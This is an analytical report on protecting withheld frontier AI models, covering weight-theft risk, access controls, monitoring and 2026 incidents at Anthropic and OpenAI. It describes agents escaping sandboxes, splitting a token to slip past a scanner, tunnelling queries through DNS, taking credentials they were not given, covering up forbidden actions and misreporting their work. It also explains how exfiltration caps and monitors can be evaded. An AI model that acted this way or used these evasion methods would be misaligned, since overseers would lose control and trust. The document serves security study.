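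The rate is low, but agents produce many completions. If a company's agents produced ten million in a month (an invented figure), a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 incidents. Most would probably do no harm, and an attempt to get around a restriction can fail. The rate also does not measure how often confidential material leaves the company, because it counts a different kind of incident.

The rate also covers only the activity that Anthropic monitored. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Problems with such agents could go uncounted in the rate. For theft, one unmonitored agent may matter more than many monitored ones, because a thief would much prefer to steer an agent that nobody is watching.

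### Copies

A serving cluster may hold many identical copies of a model behind the same controls. An attacker who can reach one can probably reach them all, so doubling the number of chips doesn't double the risk. A copy that a researcher keeps on another cluster, with different permissions and a different administrator, adds more risk than another copy on the serving cluster. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in its list of attack methods because such copies let an attacker avoid the main defences.

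Internal work produces many copies of a model that are worth stealing. A snapshot from late in training can be almost as capable as the finished model. A fine-tuned version may contain everything valuable in the original, even if a researcher made it for a minor experiment. A helpful-only version saves the thief the work of training away refusals. The team that makes an experimental copy may also protect it less carefully because they think of it as temporary, but a temporary copy can be just as useful to a thief.

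Compressed versions of a model are also attractive to thieves because they are faster to copy. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but somewhat lowers its quality. At two bytes per weight, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights fills two terabytes and takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At half a byte per weight, it fills half a terabyte and takes a little over an hour. A thief who must finish before a security team responds might well accept the slightly worse model.

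RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. LLaMA leaked online in 2023, after Meta had been sharing its weights with outside researchers. The Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

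Neither leak began with the developer's own internal use, so they are poor evidence that staff access leads to theft. They are better evidence of the risk of giving partners a copy of the weights. The partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview remotely, so a careless employee at one of them could share a login but would have no weights to post online.

The two leaks also show that deleting the original upload achieves almost nothing once strangers have downloaded the file and passed it on. By contrast, Anthropic could still close the contractor's route to Mythos Preview after two weeks. Because leaked weights have no similar remedy, a much smaller probability of weight theft can deserve more attention than a larger probability of unauthorised use.

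### How exposure grows with the number of people

A simple formula shows how the risk of weight theft depends on the number of people who can reach the weights. Let p be the chance that a theft happens through one particular person in a year, and let n be the number of people. The chance that no theft happens through that person is 1 − p. If the people are independent of each other, the chance that no theft happens through any of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

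P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that p is 0.2% a year. This number and all the others in the examples that follow are invented. There is no public record of weight thefts from which to estimate the real value of p. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one theft for two group sizes and two periods, assuming the annual risk is spread evenly over the year.

| People with access to the weights | Six weeks | One year |
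|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 300 | 6.7% | 45% |

Under the formula, risk depends on both the number of people with access and how long they have it, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other. Three hundred people with access for six weeks create about as much risk as 35 people with access for a year. A developer that needs a large team for a short project can therefore limit the risk by ending access promptly.

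A short period before an announcement does not by itself reduce the risk of theft, though, because staff can keep using the model afterward, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. If 300 people kept their access to the weights for the full year, the figure to use would be 45%. It is also doubtful that the risk is spread evenly over time. A spy who already works at the company could copy the weights on the first day, while recruiting a new one might take longer than the six weeks.

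The formula also assumes that everyone carries the same risk, which is certainly false. An administrator who manages the storage system has more opportunity than a researcher who loads the weights through a restricted tool, and a sensible attacker will approach the administrator first. Suppose that ten administrators each carry a risk of 3.1% a year and 290 researchers each carry 0.1%. The average is still 0.2%, and the total risk is still about 45%. Removing all 290 researchers would lower the total only to 27%, whereas the same cut would lower it to 2% if everyone carried equal risk.

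The assumption that each person's risk is independent also fails. One flaw in the login system could expose every account at once, and a foreign intelligence service might work on several employees in parallel. Suppose a shared flaw adds a 5% annual chance of theft however many people have access. The total risk is then about 7% with ten people, compared with 48% with 300. Reducing the number of people with access still helps a great deal, but the developer can't bring the risk below 5% without fixing the login system.

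If every theft had the same single cause, so that a theft through one person meant a theft through all of them, the total risk would be 0.2% for any number of people. If no two people could be involved in the same year, the risks would add up, and 300 people would give a total of 60%. The same p can therefore mean a total risk anywhere from 0.2% to 60%, depending on how the risks are connected. The formula shows why the number of people matters, but it can't be used to estimate a real company's exposure.

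For weight theft, n should include only people who can reach the weights, and most users of an internal model can't. For unauthorised use, it should include everyone with a login. If 3,000 people had one and each carried the same invented risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one case of misuse within a year would be 99.8%. This is essentially Lindner's argument, and it suggests that developers should plan for unauthorised use.

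### Does internal use make theft more likely?

Whether internal use raises the risk of theft depends on the alternative. Delaney and colleagues write in a footnote that an internally deployed model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" for outside attackers, such as criminal hackers and foreign states, to steal than a publicly deployed one. They give this as the reason their guide concentrates on insiders and on outsiders who work with them.

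The claim is convincing for attacks by outsiders if release means selling access through an interface. Staff keep using a model after it goes on sale, so release usually adds to the exposure from internal use. The company may need more serving clusters and more people to run them. Anyone with an account can probe the serving software or collect answers for distillation. RAND also points out that a commercial model has to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.

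The table below ranks the four ways of holding a model back, along with public release, roughly by exposure to theft. Each row includes the routes to theft in the rows above it and adds more.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the arrangement adds for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Nobody | The storage system, its backups and the people who look after them |
| Restricted study | A small named group | The machines that run the model, test tools and the testers' accounts |
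| General internal use | Staff and their agents | More serving machines, employee logins and agents' credentials |
| Partner access | Selected outside organisations as well | Partners' logins and any cloud platforms involved |
| Public release through an interface | Any customer | An account that the attacker can open without breaking in |

The ladder can mislead when protection differs from one row to the next. For example, a company may put a product through a thorough security review but let researchers work with early snapshots under looser rules, which makes the internal copies the easier target. They would still be the easier target after a release, so the looser rules are a reason to protect those copies better and don't show that releasing the model would have been safer.

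A withheld model can be harder to steal than a released one and still be more likely to be stolen, if it attracts more attempts. Delaney and colleagues themselves expect internal models to become "more attractive targets" if companies keep their best systems from the public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thieves make ten attempts to steal a released model, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a withheld model is twice as hard to steal, so that each attempt has a 0.5% chance, but attracts 30 attempts, the chance rises to about 14%. The footnote's claim about difficulty therefore doesn't settle which model is more likely to be stolen.

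According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report covers two internal models. One is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even inside the company. The other, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only, so a thief can't buy access to it instead of stealing it. But because the improvement over Mythos 5 is modest, a thief may decide that the older model is nearly as good and easier to reach.

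Release makes less difference for insiders, because much the same researchers and administrators can reach the weights before and after launch, although the company may need extra staff to run the product. It changes unauthorised use much more, because outsiders can use a withheld model only if someone breaks the rules. After release, an outsider gains less by stealing a login, since the company would have sold them one anyway, with whatever filters the product has.

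Internal use clearly raises the risk of theft compared with sealed storage. A sealed model needs no serving machines, test tools or agents, and the developer can keep it off the internet. That matters because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. RAND thought the necessary security measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. Using the model inside the company gives up much of this isolation, even if nobody outside ever gets an account.

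Even a sealed model can be stolen, because someone still has to look after the storage and the encryption keys, and a forgotten backup may be easier to reach than the original. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to count the people who can reach the weights of highly capable retired models, as well as the weights of models in use.

Sealing a model is also less effective if the company has a close relative of it in daily use, because a thief can target the relative instead. The same is true of a successor built from the same base, which OpenAI reportedly planned for GPT-6.1 Astra. Sealing protects best when the model has abilities that no other model at the company shares.

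For the newer Claude models, restricting access does little to prevent the theft of weights. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5, so its weights are about as exposed as those of any released model, and a thief who copied them would get both products.

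## Ways to limit access, and what they cost

Most people who use a withheld model never need its weights, so a developer can remove much of the weights' exposure by restricting access to them, without stopping those people's work. The restriction mainly hinders the smaller group of researchers who study what happens inside the model or train new versions of it.

### A guarded interface instead of the weights

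If a researcher's account can open the weight files, anyone who takes over the account can copy them. A guarded interface removes that permission. The researcher sends requests to a service that runs the model on machines the researcher can't log into and returns only the results. RAND observed that most uses of a model don't require free read access to all its weights, and it listed hardening these interfaces among its most urgent recommendations.

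An interface makes it much harder for a programmer, or a thief with the programmer's password, to copy the model's weights. It does little to prevent unauthorised use. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, for example, needed only to send prompts. The service behind the interface still has to load the weights, so a flaw in its software or a dishonest administrator can expose them.

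Giving staff access to the model only through a service barely affects those who just want text, but it greatly restricts interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A researcher who wants to try something new, such as replacing part of the model's activity halfway through a calculation, has to wait until someone adds that function to the service.

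The activations that such research needs are also bulky. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would generate two megabytes of activations per token. A million tokens would generate two terabytes, as much as a trillion weights at the same precision. An alarm triggered by large transfers would therefore make such an experiment hard to distinguish from a theft. The researcher can avoid moving the data by running the analysis next to the model and exporting only the results. But then the developer has to let the researcher's code run close to the weights, and someone must check or confine that code.

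Fine-tuning complicates security because it creates new weights that the developer must protect. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each experiment may leave behind another complete copy of the model. Many researchers instead train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. A stolen add-on is useless without the model it was trained for. However, training an add-on may not have the same effect as full fine-tuning, which matters to a team testing how easily a thief could train away the model's safeguards.

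### Tiers and second approvals

A developer can divide access into tiers and keep a list of who is approved for each. The lowest tier might let people prompt the model with its normal filters. Higher tiers might let them prompt a helpful-only version, fine-tune through a service or, at the top, read the weight files. Researchers apply for a tier for a particular project, and their permission expires on a set date.

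RAND urged developers to give fewer people top-tier access, which leaves a spy with fewer people worth recruiting. This helps much less if every administrator keeps that access, because administrators may pose most of the risk. Tiers also can't stop people from misusing access they need. For researchers, the main drawback is delay. A safety researcher who notices something odd in the model's answers may have to apply for a higher tier to find the cause, and may then have few colleagues with enough access to check the result.

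Anthropic requires a second employee to approve a request for access to model weights or certain other sensitive resources before the system grants it. This stops a thief who has stolen one account or an insider acting alone, but not two employees working together or an insider whose colleague approves requests out of habit. The second employee may also never see what the first one does with the access.

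The wait is worst when an experiment fails at night and nobody is available to approve the repair. Companies will be tempted to avoid this by granting longer permissions, which reduces security somewhat. An agent with an employee's login might also file a request at any hour, so the approver has to confirm that a person wants the access as well as check that the request looks reasonable.

### Fewer copies

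RAND also recommends gathering all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. The developer first has to find every copy, including backups and those left over from old experiments. It then deletes the copies it doesn't need and prevents staff from making new ones elsewhere. Anthropic has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

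Keeping the model in one central store removes the poorly protected copies that a thief would try first. It also makes that store a more valuable target, and a fault there can stop everyone's work, so the developer needs a backup too. The machines that serve the model still hold working copies in memory.

Researchers lose most when the developer deletes earlier snapshots of the model. Someone who finds deceptive behaviour in the finished model may want to test those snapshots to see when the behaviour began. The developer can keep that option open by encrypting old snapshots and moving them offline, though this makes access slower.

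### Isolated networks

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, or only a few closely controlled ones, so neither a thief nor an agent can simply send data out. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems this way after July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI describes three barriers: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines (simulated computers) that separate its work from the real machine, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

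Complete isolation is hard because the machines still need some outside services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and had teams of agents look for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and those flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. That channel is probably far too slow to leak a terabyte of weights, but it may be fast enough to leak a password.

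Isolation does not stop an employee who can enter the building with a storage device, and it also hinders research. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Researchers have to bring in data and software through approved routes. Agents that will later use live websites have to practise on stored pages, for which OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world". Engadget reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so some evaluations presumably suffer without it.

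### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Confidential computing uses special processors to protect the weights while the model is running, which encrypting stored files can't do. The weights arrive encrypted. The processor produces a signed statement of which software it is running, and a separate key server checks that software against a list of approved programs. If the software is on the list, the server sends the key. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that other programs, and even the machine's administrator, shouldn't be able to read.

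If a key server releases the weights only to approved programs, an intruder on the machine gets only encrypted data. The protection fails if an approved program has a flaw that makes it output the weights, or if an attacker can add a program to the approved list. It also hinders legitimate research. Many tools for inspecting a running model read its memory, which this protection can block, and each new version of an experiment may need approval before the key server releases the weights to it.

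RAND considered confidential computing harder to implement than its other urgent recommendations, though it found strong industry support for the approach. To defend against the most capable attackers, RAND wanted developers to go further and build hardware that holds the weights and offers only an interface for running the model, much as existing security modules hold cryptographic keys. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is adding weight protection and encryption for its more capable models, but doesn't describe the method.

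### Limits on outgoing data

The weights are far larger than most other data that needs to leave the machines holding them. A developer can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, but only about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second.

A thief can shorten both times. Compressing the weights reduces the amount to send, and using several routes at once multiplies the rate if each route has its own cap. With a compression factor c and k parallel routes, the time becomes

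t = S / (c × k × r)

A thief who shrank the weights to a quarter of their size, accepting a slightly worse model, and sent them over five routes capped at 1 megabyte a second each would cut the 11.6 days to about 14 hours. The developer can stop the thief from gaining speed through extra routes by capping the total traffic leaving the environment instead of each connection. It can do less about compression, because a thief who can read the weights can shrink them before sending anything.

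Text uses very little of this capacity. If 1,000 employees and agents each receive 100 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes a token, together they use 0.4 megabytes a second. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company could run a withheld model for its staff under a cap too low for a product with millions of customers. This is a security advantage of withholding a model, if the developer imposes such a cap. However, an interpretability researcher exporting all the activations of the model imagined earlier would have to wait two seconds for every token under the same cap.

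A thief could also send data slowly enough to avoid attention, but at 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take more than three years. The cap doesn't protect small secrets, such as a working exploit or a description of the model's architecture, which a thief can send in a moment. An intruder who controls the network software might also raise a cap set in software. RAND lists physical limits on bandwidth among the measures needed against the strongest attackers. Anthropic already restricts transfer rates out of sensitive environments at the network level, but it doesn't publish the rates.

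### Logging and alarms

A data cap helps very little if nobody notices the transfer. Logging records who opened which resource, when and from where. Automatic checks search those records for unusual patterns and alert a person. For agents, the checks also have to cover what the agent wrote and did, since an agent may cause harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

At Anthropic in April 2026, automated monitors flagged suspicious internal use of Mythos Preview after the fact. A further stage discarded 95% of the main monitor's flags, and a researcher received summaries of about 30 transcripts a week. The main monitor caught most of Anthropic's test attacks, but almost none that used the best strategy people found in an exercise with METR. The monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Anthropic logged all the reinforcement learning runs and most of the evaluations,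 so staff could investigate them later unless someone had tampered with the logs.

OpenAI set itself faster targets in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that full hour, a thief could take 360 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second, but only 3.6 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely between workloads.

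Monitoring can also undermine other protections. A full log of a hacking model's work contains its exploits, so the log needs protection too, and OpenAI had left its isolated network with outbound connections for some services, including logging. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

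### RAND's five security levels

None of these measures is enough alone, because a thief will look for the weakest route. RAND's five levels therefore rate all of a developer's protections for its weights together, by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the protection should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest |
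| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The right security level depends on what a model can do and whether someone could get similar abilities elsewhere, and RAND did not argue that every model needs SL5. The case for strong protection is therefore better for a withheld model than for an ordinary one. When RAND published the scale in 2024, frontier developers had not yet fully implemented even the measures it considered urgent. RAND thought they could complete most of those measures in about a year.

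### Anthropic's position in April 2026

The best recent evidence about a withheld model is the weight-security section of Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview. Besides the controls on approvals, storage and outgoing data, Anthropic lists several that make a stolen password less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys that work only on the genuine site. Only approved company devices can reach systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Employee devices run only pre-approved software.

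Anthropic designed these protections, part of its ASL-3 standard, to stop "unsophisticated insiders" and most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes from their scope state attackers who can chain together new zero-day flaws and, as in its February report, sophisticated insiders.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. In a footnote, Anthropic applies it to anyone who has standing access to the systems that handle its weights or can request temporary access, without mentioning skill or foreign backing. An ordinary engineer whose job involves loading the weights qualifies. The approvals and data caps presumably make theft harder for that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to prevent it.

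Anthropic doesn't give itself a RAND level in this section. Its stated aims resemble SL3 against criminals outside the company but fall short of it against insiders, and it doesn't claim the protection against states that SL4 requires. This comparison is approximate because Anthropic lists its controls but redacted some details and didn't publish tests of how well the controls resist theft.

Anthropic's distinction between criminal and state attackers may also be less clear than it was. New zero-day exploits used to be a reasonable sign of a well-funded attacker, but Mythos Preview can find and exploit such flaws itself. A criminal group with unauthorised use of a similar model would have one of the abilities that Anthropic associates with states.

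OpenAI's security level is harder to determine. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was further controlling access to model weights, but it didn't say which attackers the new controls should stop. Nothing either company has described here amounts to evidence of SL4.

### OpenAI's three restrictions in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own staff's access to its models three times in a few months, which shows more directly what a company loses by limiting internal use. OpenAI worried mainly about what the models might do, and secondarily about theft. But the restrictions used many of the same measures as those against theft, and they interrupted the same research.

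**The long-horizon model.** On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had limited and monitored internal use of the model from the start.

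In one test, the model improved a method for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to report only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour, the model found a hole in its sandbox and posted the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it.

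In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the string never appeared in one piece. A thief could use the same trick against any filter on outgoing data that searches for known patterns.

OpenAI then built tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and ask the user to review what happened. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI had resumed limited access several weeks before the July post and had seen no serious circumvention since,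 but it did not say how long access had been paused. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still tuning it to interrupt users less often.

OpenAI treated one model far more strictly. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said that a research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." This is close to sealed storage. As long as nobody runs the prototype, researchers can study what it did only from existing records.

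On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It tightened its requirements for isolation, network access, weight protection and monitoring, and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while it moved them to the stricter environments. It was moving safety and alignment research first, to limit the disruption to research on how the model behaves. A developer that takes access away can therefore decide to some extent whose work is delayed most.

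OpenAI had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, and OpenAI gave no date for them.

**The September pause.** Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) draws on OpenAI's report of the 20 September incident that led to the pause. An agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access had to identify a person from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to reach a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. It then found that the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical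 addresses, could still reach the internet. It hid questions to a chatbot inside address lookups and, after a test question worked, sent 18 more.

The monitoring worked, but the response was slow. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and this left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The agent was sending short questions, not stealing weights, but a thief copying 100 megabytes a second could take 900 gigabytes in that time.

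OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and running further tests in which it attacked its own systems. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

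The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference (running models inside the company). Evaluation isn't named separately, but it depends on inference, so it presumably resumed too. The 11 days are counted from the incident on 20 September. According to Condon, OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the halted work may have stopped for only about six days.

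Work resumed under tighter conditions. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had removed live internet access from all frontier training and set aside substantial computing power to attack its own defences continuously. OpenAI now uses the results of these attacks to help decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. In November, it added that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

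## What is learned by studying and using the model

Restrictions on a withheld model also limit what its developer can learn about it. If only a few testers may run it, the developer learns only from what those testers think to try. Mythos Preview is a good case for judging how much this matters, because Anthropic tested it for a day, opened it to staff across the company, and then published an account of what the test had missed.

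### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could go straight into coding agents that act with little supervision. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added the 24-hour review. During the review, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

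A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen quick checks in parallel. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which another model tests the model in invented situations and looks for bad behaviour. The team also audited a version of the model with the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested suppressed. Other checks looked at whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could reason without writing anything down. The team also ran the model on a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

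The team found no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning that left no written trace, which makes it more plausible that a model could make plans nobody could read. Sometimes it reported steps it hadn't carried out, and in difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

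The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an "important, overlooked detail". Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models.

### What the review missed

Anthropic later described the exercise as a coarse check on the most acute risks. The most concerning behaviours emerged only after the exercise, when staff used the model under monitoring.

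Most of the trouble arose in long sessions on computers connected to a network. Very long sessions are hard for the auditing model to fake convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers would need many such sessions to see one. The deadline also led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. In hindsight, Anthropic thought it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that faults in the tests wouldn't use up the 24 hours.

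Anthropic also describes a tradeoff that more time would not remove. Limiting access to a small group during the review keeps an unproven model away from the company's systems, but a small group can't produce the range of tasks that a whole company does, so the review is less like the use it is supposed to predict.

The review's main finding has held up, since Anthropic's much longer assessment also found no sign of coherent hidden goals. But the model could cause trouble without a hidden goal, and it did so by going too far to finish what someone had asked for.

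The model had already shown signs of this behaviour in training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, it tried to get past network restrictions to fetch data that would shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Anthropic writes that its training monitoring raised some concern, but that it was not clear how such behaviour would carry over to real work. It found out when staff used the model for real work, and it admits that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

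### The incidents in monitored use

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. In one, a user asked for code-related material and the model posted it publicly, against the user's intent. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped all similar ones, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Several times it obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not given it. In a few cases it appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and then tried to hide it.

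In a later behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. According to footnotes in the system card, the model's weights were on a separate system and it showed no ability to reach them.

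Anthropic's automated monitoring gives approximate rates for the main kinds of behaviour. A completion is one response by the model, and a transcript is the record of a whole session.

| Behaviour | Measured rate | Seen in the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
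| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Exposing confidential material to outsiders while sharing it with colleagues | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes, very occasionally |
| Covering up a forbidden action | Under one per million Claude Code transcripts | No clear case |
| Trying to manipulate another model that was judging its work | Fewer than ten cases | None found |

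These are upper limits, and most of them count completions. A long session contains many completions, so the share of sessions with an incident may be much higher than the table suggests. The figures also cover only what the monitors caught. According to Anthropic's risk update, the monitoring found several of the most serious actions and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. The first stage of monitoring also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted many computing jobs at once, but the second stage didn't pass them on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed it to focus on higher-risk behaviour.

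Anthropic changed the model's training several times to address these behaviours. The severe incidents all happened before some of the most effective changes. Anthropic also added filters against unintended data transfers, widened its automated audit and wrote new tests for reckless actions. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, and Anthropic urged outside partners not to use it where such an action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

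This is the best evidence for keeping a withheld model running. Anthropic's staff found faults that the review had missed, and the partners received a better model, with a warning. The follow-up is weaker. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations catch misbehaving models, and it expects them to be less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous.

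### How many transcripts a rare behaviour takes

A simple calculation shows why a short review is likely to miss rare behaviour. The formula for the chance of at least one theft works here too, with p as the chance that a behaviour occurs in one transcript and n as the number of independent transcripts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

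If a behaviour occurs once per million transcripts, it takes about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten thousand transcripts give only about a 1% chance.

| Transcripts examined | Behaviour occurs once per 10,000 | Behaviour occurs once per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1 million | Almost certain | 63% |
| 3 million | Almost certain | 95% |

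Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts for its whole assessment of Mythos Preview. That is plenty for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, if the tests resemble the situations that provoke it, but far too few for the cover-ups, which Anthropic's monitors found at a rate below one per million transcripts. Internal use evidently supplied many more transcripts, because if that rate is a simple count of cover-ups divided by the total number of transcripts, the total must be more than a million.

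The calculation assumes that someone notices the behaviour whenever it happens. If monitors and human reviewers catch only a fraction d of cases, the number of transcripts needed rises to about 3 / (p × d). At a hypothetical catch rate of 50%, it rises from three million to six million.

The same arithmetic limits what Anthropic can conclude from the absence of cover-ups in the final version. Suppose the old rate was one per million and staff have since produced a million transcripts with the final version. Even if the new training had changed nothing, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no cover-ups. An apparent fall in the more common behaviours is much better evidence of improvement, because there are more cases to compare.

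Anthropic uses related arithmetic to argue that a model that deliberately attacked the company would probably do so more than once, giving monitors another chance to catch it. If copies of the model decide independently whether to attack, each with the probability that maximises the chance of exactly one attack, that chance is about 37% when there are many opportunities. The argument is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the other 63% includes cases with no attack as well as cases with two or more, and most have none. Given at least one attack, the chance of a second is only about 42%. That figure would be higher for a model that attacked more readily and lower for one that attacked less readily. Even with constant monitoring, monitors may therefore get only one chance to catch the worst behaviour.

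### Volume and variety

The formula assumes that each transcript is a fresh draw from the full range of situations. An automated tester can run a million sessions without giving any employee access, which would be enough if the developer only needed volume, but a million variations on a few scenarios do not meet this assumption.

In an invented example, a behaviour occurs in only one in a thousand kinds of task, and in one in a thousand sessions of those kinds. Averaged over all tasks, it occurs once per million sessions. A tester who picks 20 kinds of task at random and runs each 150,000 times has three million transcripts, which by the formula should give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The true chance is about 2%, because that is the chance that the tester picked a kind in which the behaviour occurs. Running the same 20 kinds more times doesn't help, but testing 2,000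 kinds raises the chance of including a right one to about 86%. This is why a company full of people with different jobs can find things that a much larger automated test misses.

Replaying old prompts, as the 24-hour review did, brings some of this variety into a test, but staff had written those prompts for a less capable model. Once people had Mythos Preview, they gave it more freedom and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models, so records from the week before couldn't contain the tasks that mattered most. Small-scale trials with partners weren't enough either, since Anthropic says they turned up no serious incidents.

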